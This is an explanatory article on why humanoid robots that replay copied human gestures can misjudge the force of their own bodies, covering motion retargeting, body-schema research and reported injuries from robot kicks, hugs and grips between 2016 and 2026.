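# Robots that copy human social behavior but misjudge their own bodies

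## What a copied gesture leaves out

A person hugging a friend adjusts the squeeze by touch and from experience of their own strength, but a robot that replays the same arm movement has only a list of target positions for each joint at each moment.

Humanoid robots now hug, shake hands, high-five and dance with people. Engineers program these gestures in advance, have the robot mirror a live operator, or train it on recordings of people. A human arm is fairly light, padded with muscle and fat, and covered in skin that feels pressure. The robot's arm may have none of these properties, so the same friendly gesture can hurt someone when the robot makes it.

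Pressure is a large part of a hug. *Infants Show Physiological Responses Specific to Parental Hugs* used a sensor on mothers' palms to measure how hard the hand pressed on the infant's back. In most pairs the pressure rose from a hold to a hug to a tight hug, and it showed no significant correlation with the infant's weight. A camera would probably have recorded much the same arm posture for the hold and both hugs.

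People also set much of their force before they feel anything. When they lift an object, they guess its weight from its size, its material or the last time they lifted it, because feedback from the fingertips arrives too slowly for a smooth lift. If the guess is wrong, they use touch to correct their force. According to *The role of the anterior intraparietal sulcus and the lateral occipital cortex*, the memory behind these guesses can last for hours and carries over from one hand to the other. This evidence concerns lifting objects, but people presumably predict and correct their force in the same way when they hug.

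### From a person's movement to a robot's

The simplest way to make a robot hug is to script the motion. *Preset Motion Control*, a page of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot's documentation for its X2 humanoid, lists more than two dozen ready-made gestures. A programmer triggers the hug by sending the motion number 3008 and an area code. The request has fields for the start time and for whether to interrupt the current action, but none for how hard to squeeze or who is standing there. There may be force limits elsewhere in the robot's software, but the programmer doesn't set them when requesting the hug. *Uni G1 Documentation* has a similar menu for the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, with "hug" as action 19 and "shake hand" as action 27.

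Live mirroring puts a person back in control. *Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation of a Humanoid Robot Using IMU-Based Motion Capture* (2026) describes an operator who wears small inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration. Software converts the operator's posture to the G1's proportions, and the robot copies the operator's walking, sitting, turning and bowing with no perceptible delay. Unless a separate device sends forces back, though, the operator feels only what touches their own body. When they mirror a hug, their arms close on air and they can't feel the person the robot is holding.

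Learning from recordings takes more steps. In *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos*, Roux, De Matteïs and colleagues (2026) start from ordinary single-camera video. Their software estimates the person's posture in each frame, reduces it to 15 points on the body and scales these by the ratio of the robot's leg length to the human's. It then searches in a physics simulator for a movement that the robot can perform and that keeps the robot's points close to the scaled human ones. Roboticists call this conversion retargeting. Finally, the researchers train a motion-tracking policy, a learned controller that makes the robot follow the resulting movement while keeping its balance.

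That policy also outputs target positions for the joints. A simple controller at each joint turns the target into torque. It works much like a spring with a damper, so the motor pushes harder the farther the joint is from its target. In free air, the joint soon gets close to the target and the push fades. If someone's back is in the way, the joint stays short of its target and the motor keeps pushing.

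Suppose a robot's hand acts like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, and its commanded path ends 3 centimeters inside the other person's back. The hand then presses with 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3-kilogram bag. If the next person's back sticks out 5 centimeters farther, the same command makes the robot squeeze with 80 newtons, if its motors can deliver that much.

### Why positions contain no forces

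If two people hold the same pose, but one presses hard and the other barely touches, their recordings will look almost alike. Roux and colleagues note that reconstructions from video provide "neither contact states nor contact forces", and motion capture with markers or inertial sensors also records only movement. These recordings also leave out mass, since a heavy arm and a light one can trace the same path, and the stiffness of tissue. A recording may show two surfaces meeting, but not how far a ribcage will give or how much that hurts the person.

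A copied gesture can lose the physical contact that was part of the original. Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*, note that existing motion-capture datasets do not label who touches whom, where and when. Retargeting can then break the contact. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Whole-Body Human-Humanoid Interaction from Human-Human Demonstrations*, found that when software matches only the joint positions of two people shaking hands, the difference between human and robot proportions can keep the hands from meeting. They added a term that rewards keeping the original distances between the two bodies, but a single round of optimization still often left the robot grasping air inches from its partner's hand. A second round, which gave contact much more weight, was meant to close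 the gap.

Researchers can add the contact back as another geometric target. *VICAR* (2026), a system that learns skills from video, defines a contact as a certain part of the robot reaching a certain position and orientation at a certain time. This definition "does not model force". It is enough for hitting a table-tennis ball, one of the system's examples, but for a hug it would specify where the hands go without specifying how hard they press.

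Physics simulation supplies some of what the recording lacks. The simulator includes the robot's own masses and motor limits, so a policy trained there can learn to stay upright, and designers can reward it for keeping contact forces within a band, as Shibata and colleagues do. But the designers choose that band themselves rather than getting it from the people in the recording. The simulated partner is also crude. Shibata and colleagues give theirs a realistic body surface for the robot's depth camera, but the physics models the body as simple capsules.

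Researchers can record forces along with movement, though this is still unusual. For *ThorArena*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people wear body trackers and pull or push through hooks with force sensors. The team collected 360 sequences of six tasks: wiping a table, lifting a water container, lowering one, pulling a chair, pushing a chair and carrying something with a partner. None of the tasks was a hug or a handshake, and the sensors measured force only at the hands.

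Chair-pushing caused the most trouble when the forces were replayed on simulated robots. Three of the four controllers lasted, on average, only 73 to 81 percent of the task. The fourth almost always finished, but its developers had trained it on paired motion and force data of this kind, so the comparison favored it. The result still matters for robots that touch people, because a robot that follows a movement well in empty space may lose its balance when something pushes back.

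### Body schema and forward models

People have a working model of their own body, and this is a large part of what the recording lacks. *Body Schema in Robotics* (Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues, 2010) reviews what biologists know about this model, called the body schema, and how roboticists have used it. People and animals use the body schema to guide movement. It combines sight, touch and balance with proprioception, the internal sense of one's own posture and movement. Some of its contents, such as the position of the hand, change from moment to moment, while others, such as the size and mechanical properties of the limbs, are long-lasting. Most of it cannot be consciously inspected.

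Two patients with damaged bodily sensation show that the sense of the body that guides movement is separate from ordinary knowledge of one's body. G.L. could say where someone had touched her and mark the spot on a drawing, but could not point to it on her own body. R.S. could not feel the touch but pointed to it accurately. Similarly, a robot's data sheet may list its weight and grip strength, but those figures don't guide its movements unless the controller uses them.

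The body schema also adapts quickly. After a macaque had used a rake to pull in food for about five minutes, some neurons that had responded to objects near its hand began responding to objects along the whole rake. This did not happen when the monkey only held the rake.

A forward model uses the current state of the body and a copy of the command sent to the muscles to predict the sensations a movement will produce. In a hug, it would predict the pressure on the arms as they close. If the pressure comes earlier or is stronger than predicted, the other person is closer or firmer than expected, and the hugger can ease off. The prediction is available before slow sensory feedback arrives, and it helps distinguish the effects of one's own movement from the effects of what somebody else did.

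Long before engineers took an interest in biology, they modeled a robot arm by measuring its segments, putting the lengths into equations and calibrating the result. This works well in a factory, but it is expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an estimate that programming, much of it model-building, makes up about a third of the cost of an industrial robot system. The model also becomes wrong when a part wears or bends, or when the robot picks up a tool. Roboticists borrowed the idea of the body schema because they wanted robots to use their own sensors to acquire and correct a self-model, an internal representation of the robot's body. Some robots now learn one by moving and observing the result.

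Not everyone thought robots needed a model of their own bodies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like machines that walked using simple links between sensors and motors, with no plan or model of walking. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that this approach can achieve a lot, but they know of no feasible way to control an arm with many joints without some representation of it. In the later *Learning Body Models* (2021), Hoffmann still allows that the body may sometimes be its own best model. A padded forearm, for example, softens a squeeze without any calculation.

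When a robot touches people, what its self-model covers matters as much as whether it has one. Many self-models cover only shape, meaning the lengths of the segments and how the joints connect them. According to the 2010 review, control based on geometry alone performs unevenly when the hand has to apply force or the load on the arm changes. A robot with a perfect model of its shape can put its hand exactly in the recorded position and still have no basis for predicting how hard it will press.

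### People misjudge their own force too

Humans also misjudge the force their own bodies apply. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers. A motor began each exchange by pressing on one person's left index finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. That person then pressed on the partner's finger for three seconds. Both had been told to apply the same force they had just felt, but neither knew the other's instructions. The force grew by 38 percent per turn on average, and over eight turns it rose by 3.2 newtons.

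To find out why, the researchers tested another 12 people one at a time. A motor pressed on each volunteer's left index finger, and the volunteer tried to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with the right one. The volunteers consistently pressed too hard. When they set the force with a joystick that controlled the motor, they came much closer. Shergill and colleagues propose that the brain predicts the touch its own movement will cause and turns down the sensation, so a force feels weaker to the person who makes it. The joystick breaks the familiar link between movement and touch, so the brain no longer predicts the touch.

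The effect has replicated well. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, found it in several datasets. One dataset came from 121 people, four of whom they excluded. In it, a self-made force felt about 38 percent weaker than the same force from a motor that the volunteer controlled with a slider. Shergill and colleagues had reported a reduction of about half.

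In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016) started exchanges at 2 to 10 newtons and found that the forces settled instead of escalating without end. People working alone with one finger overshot forces below 2 newtons and undershot larger ones, so exchanges between two people should settle somewhere near that level. The 2003 pairs had started far below it, so their forces had room to climb. The 2016 study also found that 22 of 30 people who sat face to face pressed much too lightly. The researchers could not explain why, though the sight or feel of the partner's reaction was one possibility.

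A robot would not inherit this illusion by copying a person's movements, because a force sensor in its wrist gives the same reading whoever caused the push. The more basic problem with a replayed hug is that the robot may neither predict nor measure its force. Copying recorded human forces would not reliably make a hug comfortable, since people are imprecise and probably rely on the other person's reactions to adjust.

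### Kinds of contact, and four questions

How much a contact hurts depends partly on how long it lasts. A clumsy hug can involve both transient and quasi-static contact. Transient contact is a brief impact from which the struck body part can recoil, such as a swinging hand hitting a shoulder. Quasi-static contact is slow or sustained pressure, such as a squeeze or an arm pinning someone against a wall.

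Compliance is the degree to which a robot yields when pushed instead of holding its planned position. Engineers often set it through impedance control, which makes a limb behave like a spring and damper whose properties they choose. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) treats compliance as a basic requirement for robots that touch people, but notes that a humanoid has to keep its balance while it yields. Effective mass is the mass a struck person feels at the point of contact. It depends on the robot's posture and direction of movement, so the same hand at the same speed can hit lightly in one pose and heavily in another.

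Robots sometimes hurt people because they misjudge their own strength, but an injury raises four separate questions.

A robot may misjudge its body because its controller has no value for the arm's mass, or has one that a new tool or load has made wrong.

An accurate model of its own body does little to help a robot that fails to perceive the person. Shibata and colleagues describe how, at hugging distance, the partner blocks the robot's view or falls partly outside it, so software that estimates human posture fails when it matters most.

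The command may have been faulty, since an operator can start the wrong gesture, or the right one at the wrong time. On the AgiBot X2, the hug and the crossed-arms gesture have consecutive numbers, 3008 and 3009.

A robot can perform a dance exactly as its programmers intended and still hit a spectator if the organizers let people stand within reach. A barrier would prevent that injury, but a better self-model might not.

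The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes, and video alone rarely settles them all. A clip of an incident such as the stage hug in Xi'an can show the arms closing and how near the bystanders were. Investigators would need the robot's logs of commands and motor currents to find out whether a script, an operator or a learned policy closed the arms, and with how much force.

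## Humanoids that hugged, hit and kicked people in public

### The Xi'an hug

In April 2026, a humanoid robot hugged a female student during the opening ceremony of a sports meet at Xi'an Eurasia University, a private university in northwestern China. The robot was dancing with a student club when, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robocop T800 Patrols Chinese Streets*, it broke formation. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the robot turned toward the student, moved closer and pulled her into an embrace before staff separated them. She was unhurt and declined interviews.

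The university and the robot's supplier gave different explanations. A university staff member called the hug a malfunction of the AI program and denied that anyone had programmed it. After the event, the robot went back to the supplier, a company founded by alumni. When the university contacted the company, the company blamed signal interference from several drones flying at the venue, according to Rediff's *Robot's Unexpected Hug Sparks AI Safety Debate In China* (2026). The company also denied having arranged the hug.

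Drones could plausibly have disturbed the robot's radio link. Many drones and remote controls share the same radio bands, and in a crowded band commands arrive late or not at all. But a receiver normally discards a garbled command, so interference is more likely to make a robot miss an instruction than carry out a different one. This robot might have missed a stop command or a correction to its position and kept dancing in the wrong place. The hug may then have been an arm movement from the routine that happened to close around someone. This is only a guess, since the news reports contain no logs of the commands the robot received.

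Gao Huan, a deputy director of an intelligence and cognition laboratory at Chongqing Normal University, rejected the idea that the robot had become aware. Gao thought the likely causes were a motion-control fault, a badly executed movement or too few safeguards at the venue, but considered it more important to ask why the robot could still touch a person after something had gone wrong.

That question matters whichever explanation is right. Programs and radio links can both fail, so a safe show needs another way to prevent contact, such as a wider gap between dancers, a sensor that stops the arms when someone comes close, or a person ready to press the emergency stop. In Xi'an, the last safeguard seems to have been staff pulling the robot away by hand.

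Gao also pointed out that stage robots usually follow a motion script, so a human dancer who drifts out of position can get in the way of a robot that is moving as programmed. Rehearsal helps with this. In December 2025 six Unitree G1s danced close to human performers at a concert by the pop star Wang Leehom in Chengdu. eHangzhou's *Elon Musk calls Chinese humanoid robots concert performance 'impressive'* (2025) describes repeated rehearsals with the concert's production crew. One good show doesn't prove that rehearsed shows are safe, but trained dancers, unlike children in a shopping mall, at least know where the robot's arms and legs will go.

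### Kicks and slaps

The worst injury in these cases happened on November 12, 2025, but the public learned of it only nine months later. A robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten trip to the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. Her mother, Ms. Wang, watched the security footage several times and described it to a reporter for 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). At about 10:15 the children were standing around the robot. A worker was controlling it as it came closer, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. Its foot hit the girl, who had not moved, on the left side of her upper lip and knocked her down. She lost one front tooth on the spot, a second came loose and fell out, and she lost two more during treatment because the kick had damaged her gums. Doctors closed the cut with three stitches, and she has since had five laser treatments for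 the scar.

A museum manager said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The operator worked for Anda Chuangzhan, the company that runs the museum's exhibits. The manager said the robot was in a training rehearsal and was not part of the scheduled tour, but Wang said the kindergarten had come specifically to watch a robot performance. She also said there was no barrier or warning line, and nobody was assigned to keep the children back. An Anda Chuangzhan manager later told the newsweekly 中国新闻周刊 (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应*, 2026) that Unitree had made the robot. The company settled with the family in late August on undisclosed terms. The museum still puts on robot shows, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026).

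Nothing in these accounts suggests the robot performed the kick badly. Heise's *Everybody was Kung Fu Fighting* reports that Unitree trains the G1 in simulation on an open dataset of motion-capture recordings. That training can produce a clean kick without adding any check for a child in the foot's path.

In December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked a man whose movements it was copying. Unitree had announced a full-body teleoperation platform the month before, with martial arts and boxing among its uses (Yicai Global, 2025). In the clip, which appeared on the Chinese video site Bilibili on December 25, a man in a motion-capture suit shadow-boxes beside the robot. The robot follows his movements after a delay of about a second, according to Futurism. It then ends up in front of him and kicks him in the groin, and when he drops to his knees, the robot does the same.

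The accounts differ on what went wrong. Notebookcheck describes a robot that missed one of the man's turns but still delivered the next kick. Lam (2025), in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*, describes a robot that copied his kick exactly and hit him because of where he was standing. The Asia Business Daily reported an explanation attributing the kick to the delay between recognizing a movement and responding to it, which might eventually fall to about 0.1 seconds. A person moving at 1 meter per second covers a meter during a one-second delay, but only 10 centimeters in 0.1 seconds. A faster response would therefore have made it easier for the man to judge where the robot's foot would go, but it would not have helped if the robot was facing him and copied his kick perfectly.

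Either way, the suit recorded the man's movements, and nothing in the reports suggests that the system used his position to keep the robot's foot away from him. The hit did not stop the copying, since the robot went on to imitate his collapse. Malay Mail (2025) quoted his description of the clip, in which he called the session "an algorithm development experiment", and his advice to viewers to protect themselves. Unlike the girl in Xiangyang, he knew what kind of movement was coming because he had just made it himself.

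Two more people were hurt at shows early in 2026. In February, a humanoid about 1.6 meters tall left its planned path at a shopping center in Chengdu and knocked over an elderly person in the front row, who was bruised. 中国新闻周刊 reported that this show had no physical barrier either. In March, a dancing robot in Shaanxi province hit a child in the face with its arm.

The evidence for the March slap is thin. The fullest description is in *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi*, an entry in an online monitor run by the OECD. Software writes the monitor's summaries from news reports. According to this one, the robot was dancing in a mall, failed to detect the child and continued its routine after the blow. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, attributes what is apparently the same injury to a G1 at a festival in "Shanxi", the neighboring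 province. The Asia Business Daily, which published Lim's article, also placed Xi'an, a city in Shaanxi, in Shanxi, so the province is probably a spelling mistake. The two accounts also differ on whether the robot was in a mall or at a festival, unless the festival took place in the mall.

On June 1, 2026, a robot in a clown wig was performing martial arts at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, when it hit a boy in the stomach with a spinning kick. He crouched in pain. Lim reports that the boy had leaned in close during the kick. His mother said he was not seriously harmed, according to *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI. The database's editor noted the lack of clear barriers, said the robot was "likely" a G1, and recorded that nobody had established the exact cause.

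Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, is more confident about the model. Below the headline, Prada also reports engineers saying that the robot functioned "as intended", but the article never identifies them. The remark is believable, though, because a preset spinning kick would look much the same whether or not someone was leaning into its path. Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons, but that figure may come from confusing the force with the torque of the robot's joints, which Prada gives as over 100 newton-meters.

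A robot can also keep hitting without its main sensors. At a robot fight in Shenzhen in July 2026, one EngineAI T800, a 75-kilogram Chinese humanoid, kicked another's head off. TechNode's *Elon Musk says robot fights are fun* (2026) reports that the headless robot kept throwing punches without its head-mounted sensors, controlled by the computer in its torso.

In September, a humanoid from the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports that the robot was supposed to be mimicking human movements, but gives no cause beyond an apparent malfunction.

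On October 8, the Colombian streamer Westcol played music during a live broadcast in Medellín to show off a robot's dance routine. The robot's arm hit him on the back of the head and knocked him down, but he was not seriously injured. Later in the stream the robot kicked in the glass door of a display cabinet, possibly because of an operator's mistake, then fell over, twitched and shut down. 快科技's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026) attributes the blow to his head to a preset dance movement and the robot's poor perception of nearby people and objects. The article identifies the robot as a G1, but Westcol called it a T800. The height given in the article, about 1.7 meters, fits the T800 far better, since a G1 is only about 1.3 meters tall.

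### The suspended H1

In 2025, an H1, a larger Unitree humanoid, thrashed while hanging from a crane, possibly because of a different kind of failure. Laboratories often hang a humanoid from a strap during tests so that it won't hit the floor if it falls, but the strap can invalidate an assumption the robot relies on to balance.

A humanoid stays upright by constantly correcting itself. In Huanqiu's *机器人跳群舞,有啥“基本功”*, the robotics researcher Huang Siyuan explains that dancing robots use inertial sensors to measure their posture and force sensors to measure the contact under their feet. They use these readings and vision to adjust their movements within milliseconds.

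Suppose a 50-kilogram robot leans until its center of mass is 4 centimeters in front of its ankles. Gravity tips it forward with a torque of about 20 newton-meters (50 × 9.8 × 0.04). The ankle motors press the toes into the floor with slightly more torque. The floor pushes back, the body swings upright and the measured tilt shrinks, so the controller reduces the torque.

If the same robot hangs with its feet in the air, the strap largely determines the angle of its body. The controller detects a tilt and sends the same 20 newton-meters to the ankles. With no floor to push against, the feet snap to the end of their range and the tilt remains. Some controllers make the motors push harder the longer the error lasts. The robot may also take a quick step to stop a fall that isn't happening. Each swing of a heavy leg twists the hanging body the other way, and the inertial sensor detects a new tilt.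 The controller responds with another swing, so corrections that would have steadied the robot on the ground can keep it thrashing.

A learned controller can fail in the same situation for another reason. If its training in simulation included only standing, walking and stumbling, its output may be close to arbitrary when a strap holds up the torso and the feet carry no weight.

Of these cases, this would come closest to a robot misjudging its own body. The controller might have the right mass and length for every limb and still wrongly predict that pressing down with a foot will turn the torso. It would be wrong about what the body is touching, and therefore about what its movements can do. Engineers can guard against this by making the software check that the feet are carrying weight before it turns on the balance controller. If somebody started that controller while the robot was still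 hanging, the error could also count as a faulty command.

The evidence that hanging from a crane confused the robot's balance controller is weak. It comes from combining two machine-written entries in the OECD monitor. *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, from May 2025, attributes the robot's movements to badly tuned algorithms that were trying to rebalance it, but its summary does not mention a crane. *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, from July 2025, describes the robot hanging from a crane but gives no technical cause. Neither summary identifies who diagnosed the fault. A broken sensor or an ordinary software bug could also make a robot thrash.

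The two entries probably describe separate events. In the May entry, the robot was being tested in China, knocked over the computer controlling it, and stopped thrashing only when someone cut the power. In the July entry, the crane collapsed and the robot narrowly missed nearby technicians. The May entry would probably have included a collapsed crane. But neither summary gives a laboratory or an exact date, and old clips often resurface as news, so both could still be garbled descriptions of a single event.

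A G1 may have failed in a similar way during a performance in China. It lost its balance, hit the ground and flailed in all directions. One limb bloodied the nose of a man, apparently its operator, who had come within reach of its legs while trying to keep it from falling. This account comes from Briefly's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, a digest of another outlet's story. Malayil's *Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks child during public demonstration in China* places the injury earlier in 2026. A controller that keeps trying to balance a robot lying on its back would produce this sort of flailing, but so might a routine for getting up, or the dance itself if it kept playing.

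### Which failures explain the injuries

The table applies the four questions about an injury to the main cases. "No sign" means only that the published accounts contain no evidence of that failure.

| Case | Did the robot misjudge its body? | Did it fail to perceive the person? | Was the command faulty? | Was crowd control poor? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang kick, November 2025 | No sign | Yes, or it ignored her | Yes, by the museum's account | Yes | Strong on the injury and operator error; no logs |
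| Mirroring kick, December 2025 | Possibly, if it missed a turn | Probably | No sign, but the copy may have been late | Not a public show; the man stood within reach | Good video; explanations conflict |
| Chengdu collision, February 2026 | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Yes | Moderate on the collision; weak on the cause |
| Shaanxi slap, March 2026 | No sign | Yes, by the OECD's summary | No sign | Probably | Weak; accounts disagree on the setting |
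| Xi'an hug, April 2026 | No sign | Probably | Possibly, if interference disrupted it | Dancers shared the space by design | Good on the sequence; weak on the cause |
| Xinjiang kick, June 2026 | No sign | Probably | Unknown | Yes | Good on the kick; cause not established |
| Medellín blow, October 2026 | No sign | Yes, by the news account | No sign for the blow; possibly for the later kick | Yes | Moderate; livestreamed, but the model is in doubt |
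| G1 nose injury, early 2026 | Possibly | Unknown | No sign | He stepped in to catch it | Weak; secondhand |
| Suspended H1, 2025 | Probably, if the balance explanation is right | Not the main problem | Possibly, if someone started the controller too early | Not a public show; technicians stood close | Weak; machine-written summaries |

In Xiangyang, Shaanxi and Xinjiang, the robots probably replayed preset movements without sensing the people around them, and nobody had kept those people at a safe distance. In Xiangyang, an operator also started the movement at the wrong time. A faulty self-model is a poor explanation for the two kicks in particular, because a robot needs a controller that handles its weight and momentum quite well to spin on one leg and kick without falling. A better self-model would have made the kick steadier, but the child would still have been in the way. A barrier,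 or a sensor that blocked the kick whenever someone was near, could have prevented the injury.

The robots in these shows may well have had no estimate of how much a kick would hurt a child, which is a gap in what they can predict about their own bodies. But no spinning kick should touch a five-year-old at any force, so such an estimate would help only if the robot also detected the child and had rules for what to do next.

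Some operators take precautions. An amusement park manager, given the pseudonym Huang Nan by 中国新闻周刊, said the park bans large, fast movements while robots interact with children. It has four regular operators, posts a safety attendant at every show and clears the crowd before big moves. Huang said such measures are voluntary, and operators don't know what would count as compliance because the industry has no common standard. Almost anyone can learn to work the remote control, and in 2025 one leading manufacturer's humanoid cost as little as 99,000 yuan (about US$14,000).

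### Missing numbers and logs

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate how often these robots hurt people, such as how many perform in public or how many hours they spend within reach of an audience. Rental figures are a rough substitute. The research firm iiMedia put China's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and expected it to pass 10 billion in 2026. One rental platform, Botshare, received more than 1,000 orders for the 2026 Spring Festival holiday, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots steal show at festival gala*, but an order could mean one robot for an afternoon or several for a week. If the number of shows grew close to tenfold, injuries would rise sharply even if each show were as safe as before.

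The same gap makes it hard to compare manufacturers. Unitree's robots appear in most of these cases, but that may reflect how many of its robots are in use, since science museums often request the brand by name.

The number of unreported injuries is also unknown. The Xiangyang kick became news because the family and the companies could not agree on compensation. The family wanted 150,000 yuan, and Anda Chuangzhan offered 20,000 on top of medical costs as humanitarian aid, without admitting liability. If they had settled in the first month, the injury might never have become public. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because a clear video of a kick in the groin can spread around the world in two days, while a bruised shoulder at a store opening probably goes unrecorded.

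Incident databases repeat these gaps and sometimes add mistakes. The OECD's entry for the Xi'an hug, *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact*, presents the supplier's claim about drone interference as fact. Its entry for Xiangyang, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, is dated August 2026, and the summary omits that the kick happened in November 2025. Sorting the entries by date would therefore put this kick last, although it was the first of these strikes on children.

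The monitor's software can also contradict itself within one entry. In the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, it classified most of the articles about the mirroring kick as reports of an incident with physical harm, but classified one as a hazard on the grounds that the article reported no injury. Its explanations of the cause range from a technical delay to a fault in measuring distance. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* attributes an H1's lunge at a visitor during a festival in Tianjin in February 2025 to "a programming or sensor error", which could describe almost any robot malfunction. The editor of the AI Incident Database was more careful about the Xinjiang kick, but still had to work from press reports.

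Logs could settle the dispute over the Xi'an hug. Logged readings from the H1's feet and inertial sensor could also confirm or rule out the balance explanation for its behavior. In Xiangyang, Wang's family repeatedly asked for the operating logs, the operator's qualifications and training records, and any investigation report. They had received none of these when Wang spoke to reporters in August 2026, nine months after the kick.

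## Robots that gripped or followed people

### The Moscow chess robot

On July 19, 2022, a chess-playing robot at the Moscow Open broke a seven-year-old boy's finger. According to Assembly's *How to conduct a robot risk assessment*, the robot was a six-axis tabletop arm with a two-finger gripper, and it was playing three opponents at once.

A chess player usually captures in one quick movement, lifting the opponent's piece away while putting their own in its place. A robot with a single gripper has to remove the captured piece before it can fetch its own. In between, the square is empty and the robot's turn can look finished. McGourty, in *Chess robot breaks boy's finger*, reports that the robot had just taken a piece off d1. The boy recaptured at once, forgetting that the robot still had to put its own piece there, and the gripper came down while his hand was on the square.

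It isn't clear whether the robot was putting a piece down or picking one up. If it was finishing its capture, the gripper would have been carrying a piece and may have pinned the finger rather than grasped it. The Washington Times (2022) describes a gripper that reached for the piece the boy had just set down and closed on his finger instead. Ryan Calo, a University of Washington professor who read several accounts, also thought the robot was reaching for a piece, according to Michigan Public's *Are robots masters of strategy, and also grudges?* (2022).

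Calo said the programmers should have made the robot tell a thumb from a pawn. That may have required new sensors as well as new software. In 2010, New Atlas' *'Chess Terminator' robot takes on former champ Kramnik in blitz match* described a robot by the same designer, Konstantin Kosteniuk, that had no camera and used sensors in the pieces to detect moves. The 2022 robot may have been a newer version, since the 2010 robot's gripper had three prongs. But if it worked the same way, it could detect a piece on d1 but not the hand above it. A gripper that checks only whether it has closed on something would also count a child's finger as a successful grasp, because the finger is about as thick as the neck of a chess piece.

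Robin Kirschner, a robotics researcher at the Technical University of Munich, said in an interview with the university's robotics institute, MIRMI, that the Moscow arm was not tactile. Tactile arms sense contact with an obstacle and can stop in response.

An emergency stop might have frozen the chess robot's arm with the boy's finger still in the gripper. Two people struggled for about 15 seconds to get the finger out. Nobody has published a technical explanation, but a chess program normally keeps a firm grip until it is time to put a piece down. Many industrial grippers also stay closed when the power fails so that they don't drop their load. Freeing a trapped finger requires either a command to open the gripper or a grip weak enough for a person to pry apart. Safety standards generally allow less force on a trapped body part than in a brief impact.

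The organizers put much of the blame on the boy. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the boy had hurried and should have given the robot time to answer. Sergey Smagin, a vice president of the Russian Chess Federation, said the boy had apparently violated "certain safety rules". Smagin also called the robot "absolutely safe", according to Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy’s Finger*. Lazarev conceded that its operators would have to think about better protection. The boy finished the tournament with his finger in a cast, and volunteers wrote down his moves.

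In November 2023, an industrial robot gripped and killed a worker at a vegetable packing plant in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. The news agency Yonhap reported that the man, a robotics company employee in his forties, was checking the robot's sensors when the arm grabbed him and pushed him against a conveyor belt. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, and its software apparently failed to distinguish him from a box.

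Both machines gripped a person as they would an object, but the South Korean robot imitated no social behavior. Its job was to stack boxes without a human partner, and the man was near it only to inspect it. Deaths like this predate social robots. *Robot hazards* (2018) traces the first to 1979 and describes another in Japan in 1981, when an arm that failed to sense a man pushed him to his death. Unhooking the wire fence around the arm would have cut its power. Factories can try to keep people away from their robots, but a chess player has to reach into the space where the gripper works.

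### The security robot and the toddler

On July 7, 2016, a K5 security robot made by Knightscope collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The K5 is a wheeled machine about 1.5 meters tall that weighs 300 pounds (136 kilograms). It patrols among shoppers at a slow walking pace, as a guard might, but doesn't imitate human gestures.

In *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, Crowe (2016) reports that the boy's mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving. She also said it ran over his right foot. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, she said she got in front of the robot and tried to push it back. The boy had a scrape on his leg and some swelling, but no serious injury.

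In its incident report, Knightscope (2016) wrote that the boy ran toward the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then "ran backwards directly into the front quarter of the machine", at which point it stopped and he fell. Knightscope's Stacy Stephens told KTVU, based on the robot's video, that the robot veered away and stopped before the boy ran into it. In the written report, by contrast, the robot was apparently still moving when they collided.

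The K5 registered no vibration alert, and its motors did not report the fault that Knightscope says an obstacle would cause. Stephens took this as evidence that the robot had not run over anyone. But if Teng is right, the sensors missed a child's foot under a 136-kilogram machine. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) interpreted the missing alert as an admission that the sensors had failed to register an obstacle. Knightscope could have tested this by rolling a K5 over a dummy foot to see whether the alerts went off, but its report mentions no such test.

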